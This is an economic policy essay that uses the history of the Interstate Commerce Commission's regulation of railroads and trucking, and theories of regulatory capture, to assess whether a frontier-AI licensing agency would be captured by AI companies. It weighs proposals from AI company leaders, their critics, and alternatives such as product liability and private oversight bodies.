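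Stigler's table shows that the number of licensed carriers, including bus companies, fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 16,003 in 1967. Yet truck freight grew enormously in those years, and carriers filed about 84,000 applications for new certificates. The commission said in its defence that it approved more than 80 percent of applications, according to an article from the late 1970s on the website of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. But truckers were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for existing certificates, which they would have had little reason to do if new ones were easy to get. The high approval rate may mean that truckers mostly applied for narrow permissions that no incumbent would oppose.

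Court rulings in the 1950s gave an unusually clear measure of what regulation did to prices. Congress had exempted farm products from the commission's control, and the Supreme Court decided that the exemption covered uncooked poultry and frozen fruit and vegetables. Moore reports that shipping rates then fell by a third on average for fresh poultry, by 36 percent for frozen poultry, and by 19 percent for frozen fruit and vegetables. Shippers also thought the service improved.

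The owners of trucking firms and their unionised drivers shared the gains from regulation. *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* (Rose 1988) reports that in the decade before deregulation, union drivers in regulated trucking earned 50 percent more than non-union truckers and 13 percent more than union members in other blue-collar jobs. The paper draws on estimates that Moore published in 1978 and on Rose's own later work. After deregulation, the union premium over non-union wages fell below 30 percent, which cost union drivers between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year, according to *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (Rose 1987). Owners lost as well. *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose 1985) used trucking firms' share price responses to news of deregulation to estimate that expected profits fell by 8 to 19 percent of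 the firms' total value.

Stigler's theory fits the truckers but not the railroads, which did badly under the same commission. The railroads earned an average return of only 2.2 percent on shareholders' equity between 1970 and 1975, and their share of freight between cities fell from 61 percent in 1940 to 35 percent in 1978. If the commission was still pro-railroad when Stigler was writing, as his readers supposed, it was not helping the railroads much.

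### Why did the protection end?

The government removed much of the regulation while the industry was still fighting to keep it, which is odd if regulation exists to serve the industry. Presidents Ford and Carter appointed commissioners who favoured competition, and the commission began loosening its own rules in the late 1970s. The American Trucking Associations and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought this in hearings, in court and in Congress. They lost most of the controls they were defending, but stopped Congress from abolishing them altogether. According to Econlib, Congress acted partly because the commission was going to deregulate anyway, and Congress wanted to confirm some of its changes and limit others.

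The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 reversed the burden of proof, so an incumbent that objected to a new service had to show that the service would harm the public convenience. The incumbent's own loss of revenue was not enough. In 1987 truckers filed more than 9,500 applications, and only 56 drew protests. The number of licensed carriers rose from about 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990, and the old certificates became almost worthless. Rates for full truckloads fell by about 25 percent after inflation between 1977 and 1982. The recession may account for some of the fall, but one study of trucking within Florida, which Rose cites, found a 15 percent drop after allowing for fuel prices and the type of shipment.

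Stigler dismissed the idea that the commission could be improved by preaching to the people who appointed its members, but new appointments did change it. His defenders could say that political support had shifted first, since the campaign for deregulation included large companies such as Sears and DuPont, which shipped a lot of freight and so had a great deal to gain. But large shippers had been paying the higher rates for more than forty years, and his theory doesn't explain why they didn't win sooner.

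Stigler's theory also leaves out the regulators. Benson (2002), in *Regulatory Disequilibrium and Inefficiency*, observes that the approach Stigler founded generally treats legislators as the suppliers of regulation and ignores the agencies that run it. In trucking, however, the ICC acted before Congress did.

Posner had raised a broader objection six years before the 1980 Act. He preferred Stigler's theory to its rivals, but thought it could explain almost any outcome. An industry with a few large firms can organise easily, and one with many small firms has more votes, so the theory can explain protection for either. He counted only three studies that had really tested it, including both of Stigler's, and thought only the one on truck weights clearly supported it. Most other evidence came from industries that researchers had chosen because they already seemed to fit the theory. He also noted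 that the theory's supporters had largely ignored the new rules on pollution and car safety, which did not look like favours to any industry.

Sam Peltzman, another economist, revised the theory in 1976 to allow for some of this. In his version, as Carrigan and Coglianese describe it, regulators want political support from customers as well as from the industry, and choose the policy that wins the most support overall. A simple example shows why the industry would then rarely get everything it wanted. Suppose it costs $20 to carry a load, and customers will send 100 loads minus one for every dollar of the price. A monopolist would charge $60, carry 40 loads and make a profit of $1,600. If a regulator cuts the price to $55, the monopolist carries 45 loads and makes $1,575. The cut costs the company only $25 and gains its customers $212.50, so a regulator who wants the customers' support has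 good reason to make it.

At the other extreme, raising the price from the competitive level of $20 to $25 would earn the industry $375 and cost customers $387.50. The two amounts are nearly equal, so a regulator would raise the price if the companies were even slightly better organised than their customers. The regulated price should therefore fall between $20 and $60 and move when either side gains or loses influence.

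This version fits the railroads better than Stigler's does. By the 1970s regulation was protecting very little of the railroads' profit, and they campaigned for deregulation. It fits trucking less well, because Rose's share-price results suggest that the owners still had a good deal to lose. Peltzman's model can explain the owners' defeat if customers had gained influence, but unless someone measures that influence separately, this is the kind of flexible explanation that Posner complained about.

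Regulation may also benefit both sides. Mahoney (2025) explains utility commissions as a long-term bargain between firms and governments. A company cannot move a power station once it is built, so the government could force prices below cost. The company could also overcharge customers who have no other supplier. A commission that limits prices but allows a fair return protects each side from the other. Railroads cannot move their track either, and the 1920 Act, which controlled rates and set a target of a fair return, can be read as a similar bargain. That reasoning does not justify keeping new truckers out, because a trucker whose route stops paying can drive a different one.

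## Does the case show that AI companies would capture their regulator?

In *Free to Choose* (1980), the economist Milton Friedman made the commission his main example of "the natural history of government intervention." *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation* (Boehm, 2024) quotes his account. Friedman says that reformers demand action against a real or imagined evil, and people with their own interests join them. Once the agency exists, those people try to use its power for their own benefit, and "generally succeed." Because Friedman treats the reformers as sincere, his account leaves more room for public-spirited motives than Stigler's theory does.

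In July 2023, Senators Graham and Warren (2023), in *When It Comes to Big Tech, Enough Is Enough*, proposed a federal commission to license and police the largest technology companies. They listed five earlier agencies as precedents, starting with the ICC. Their bill targeted companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon, not AI in particular. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the Senate for an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities." He was calling for AI licensing, a rule that a developer must have government permission to train or release certain models.

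Critics used the same precedent against them. Langlois, an economist at the University of Connecticut, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that the records of the ICC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) should make Congress hesitate. Boehm wrote in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that the railroads quickly captured the ICC and used it to entrench a cartel and slow the growth of trucking. That account leaves out the years from 1906 to 1917, when the commission held railroad rates down. Boehm also says the trucking rules benefited the railroads, but the clearest winners were established truckers and their drivers.

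Other critics barely rely on the commission. The economist Bruce Yandle mentions it only in passing in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, and bases his argument on his own theory of "bootleggers and Baptists." Both groups favour a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because it closes the legal shops they compete with. Yandle argues that regulation is especially durable when it has both kinds of supporter. He thinks Altman could be both, sincerely worried about AI and likely to profit if his company helps write the standards for everyone else.

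Thierer's letter answering the two senators, *A Bipartisan Plan to Limit Big Tech*, blamed older regulatory systems "captured by old players" but named none. He and Neil Chilson set out the reasoning in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They argue that an agency that oversees one industry shares that industry's interest in avoiding disruption, and that incumbents that help design the first rules can raise their rivals' costs. This argument could hold even if historians are wrong about the railroads. But Thierer and Chilson simply assert that all agencies tend toward capture, so they need a record like the commission's to support that claim.

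To use that record against an AI agency, a critic has to show that AI companies want regulation, that licences would shut out newcomers, that the agency would serve the companies it licensed, and that having no agency would be better.

### Do AI companies want regulation?

Some leaders of AI companies want regulation, though they disagree about what kind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three proposals, all limited to the most powerful AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, starting with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI now favours an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

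David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His charge became more plausible in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep pace. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

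AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build a barrier against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

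The plan resembles a railroad pool, because each company could gain by secretly breaking the agreement and they want the government's help to make it work. The railroads eventually got that help, including the antitrust exemption of 1948. But a pool existed to keep prices up, while Amodei's stated purpose is to prevent harm to people outside the industry. A slowdown might both make AI safer and spare the companies an expensive race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it. But Karpf's conclusion is the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks the unregulated race is dangerous and objects to letting the industry police itself.

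A narrower arrangement might avoid the need for a broad antitrust exemption. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that companies risk breaking antitrust law when they share safety information directly, and suggests that the government or a private oversight body could pass it between them. That would help with shared research, but it would not let companies agree on a pace.

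The industry is also divided. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, refused to join the slowdown, citing liability and competition. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that plaintiffs are making the same argument in a lawsuit against four of Meta's rivals. Companies have often lobbied for weaker rules or none. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the size at which a model counts as advanced. It adds that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. When California passed SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI safety law, Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*.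 OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with" the law.

Kolko's critics accused him of confusing railroads that accepted a mild law with railroads that wanted a strong one. OpenAI's response to SB 53 looks like acceptance of a mild law, but Anthropic's position does not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the rules Amodei proposed in June 2026 went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Anthropic may therefore be a clearer case of wanting strong regulation than most railroad presidents were, but its motive is harder to establish. Even Sacks allowed in March 2026 that the motive might be ideological, as MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. In Yandle's theory, a sincere company can still profit from a rule that excludes its competitors, so the rule's effect matters more than the company's motive.

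### Would licences shut out newcomers?

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, compared an AI licence to a driving licence, which people get by showing that they can drive. Sacks made a similar comparison as an insult when he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. A trucking certificate was different because the commission asked whether a route needed another trucker, and it let the truckers already there object. Neither Altman's request nor Amodei's proposal includes a test of need. Under either, a developer would have to show that its model was safe, however many similar models were already on sale.

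A safety test can still keep companies out if it costs too much. The usual answer is to apply the test only above a certain size. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could help the whole industry. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that worries about regulatory barriers made little sense for "billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already excludes almost everyone.

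Ball objects that a fixed threshold will cover more and more companies. Suppose a test costs $20 million and applies to any model trained with more computation than $500 million buys today. The test adds at most 4 percent to the cost of training. If the price of computation halves every year, the same training will cost $62.5 million in three years, and the test will add 32 percent. A startup could afford to train the model by then, but the test would be a serious expense. A threshold in dollars, or one that rises each year, would avoid this.

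Ball thinks even a moving threshold has problems. Developers change their models almost weekly, so it is unclear which version needs approval. Several thresholds also failed to cover the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. He would regulate the company instead of the model, covering its internal practices and everything it develops. Small firms would stay unregulated for longer, though someone would still have to decide when a company was large enough to be regulated.

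Slow approvals could be a barrier too. Commenting on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the federal office responsible for testing would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Long delays would hurt a startup with one product more than a company with many. Truckers faced a similar problem when the commission suspended their rates to investigate a competitor's complaint.

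Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, makes the strongest case from experience in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). His agency oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He found that the licences enriched their holders and created near-monopolies, and that companies used the resulting political power to weaken their public obligations. But the FCC had to exclude some broadcasters because two on the same frequency interfere with each other, and Wheeler himself notes that AI models are not scarce in this way.

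He also points out that anyone can download open models and modify them, which would make "pirate AI" easy. Foreign models pose a similar problem for a licensing system. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well in July 2026, Sacks treated it as evidence that approval requirements would slow American companies while China caught up, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). If he is right, an American licence would burden the companies that hold it, so it would be odd for them to seek one as protection. It would protect them only if the government also restricted the open and foreign alternatives. The closest parallel to the trucking law of 1935 would therefore be a rule that extended frontier licensing to free models that pose little danger but take customers from paid ones.

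### Would the agency serve the companies it licensed?

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts about industry influence. None of the experts worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The researchers counted an outcome as capture only if it both went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence.

Most of the experts did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about corrosive capture, in which industry influence weakens or prevents regulation instead of turning it against competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One of the doubters reasoned that AI companies were not trying to keep competitors out because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason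 no longer holds, because by September 2026 Karpf was describing Anthropic as having made a profit for two quarters in a row and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The interviews are more useful on how companies influence policy. Experts named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named lobbying and similar advocacy in 13, and withholding or selectively releasing information in nine. One former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details because they have the figures and the government does not. Another expert, who compared the AI industry to the young nuclear industry of the 1950s, expected officials to move into company jobs, saying that most credible leaders on AI policy either have ties to the industry or would seek work in it after leaving government.

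Companies can gain this influence without a licensing system or even an agency, since a legislature that relies on them for information is open to it too. An agency with its own experts might resist it better. Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical knowledge in government and giving AI researchers funding from outside industry. Their evidence is expert opinion, though, collected when the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

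The Trump administration has since shown that it can act against a leading company. On June 12, 2026, two days after Amodei called for a legal power to block dangerous models, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that such actions amount to licensing in practice, although the president's June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

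The withdrawal hardly looks like a favour to Anthropic, and the administration's hostility to the antitrust exemption is also evidence against the leading companies controlling the administration. But the ICC refused the railroads' requests for years before Congress changed the commission's purpose in 1920, so a regulator's early conflict with an industry does not rule out protecting it later. The policy may also depend on who is in office. Sacks warned in late June that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

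### Is no agency better than a captured one?

Trucking probably didn't need the commission to keep prices down. Competition could do that, and rates fell after Congress loosened the controls. This worked because the people paying too much were customers, who could switch to a cheaper trucker. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have been a customer of the model's developer, and competition gives the developer little reason to protect that person. It may even encourage the developer to release the model sooner.

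Suppose a $20 million test would prevent an expected $500 million of harm to outsiders, and the developer would have to pay damages for only $10 million of that harm. Without regulation, the developer saves $10 million by skipping the test. If an agency requires the test but also favours incumbents, which costs customers $100 million, the public is still $380 million better off than with no agency. If the test would prevent only $50 million of harm, the same agency leaves the public $70 million worse off. Whether to have an agency therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the models are, which the history of railroad rates does not help us estimate.

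Corrosive capture could leave an agency too weak to refuse anyone, so the harm would continue and dangerous models would have an official endorsement. But if the industry mainly wants to avoid rules, having no agency would suit it, and the fear of capture is a reason to build a stronger agency. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate warnings about capture because the warnings seem to serve the companies' own interests.

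Safety regulation also has a different record from price regulation. Posner noted that rules on pollution and car safety did not look like favours to any industry. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) replied to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

Opponents of an agency propose alternatives. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. This avoids entry control, and it would work well if developers expected to pay for all the harm they caused. In the invented example, they expect to pay for only a fiftieth of it. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company responsible is worth. Thierer and Chilson would leave AI to existing agencies that know particular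 uses, such as medicine or transport. They argue that a regulator for every use of AI would need expertise in the whole economy. Their objection is weaker against an agency limited to frontier models. For those models, Ball thinks only the developer can take primary responsibility for many of the safeguards.

Ball proposes that the government authorise several private oversight bodies, which developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met its body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Because the bodies would compete, no single regulator could close the market as the commission did. But developers would choose their own overseers, which would have a reason to be lenient to win their business. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that private assessors are needed, because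 there are only about five frontier developers and the government might assess them faster and more independently.

Wheeler shares much of the critics' hostility to licences but still wants a new agency. He calls Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" and would keep its standards and regulator but drop the licence. The agency would work with companies and civil society on standards for the effects of AI, much as building codes require a house to withstand an earthquake without prescribing how to drive each nail. The standards would apply to every provider, including the makers of open models that a licence for large developers would miss.
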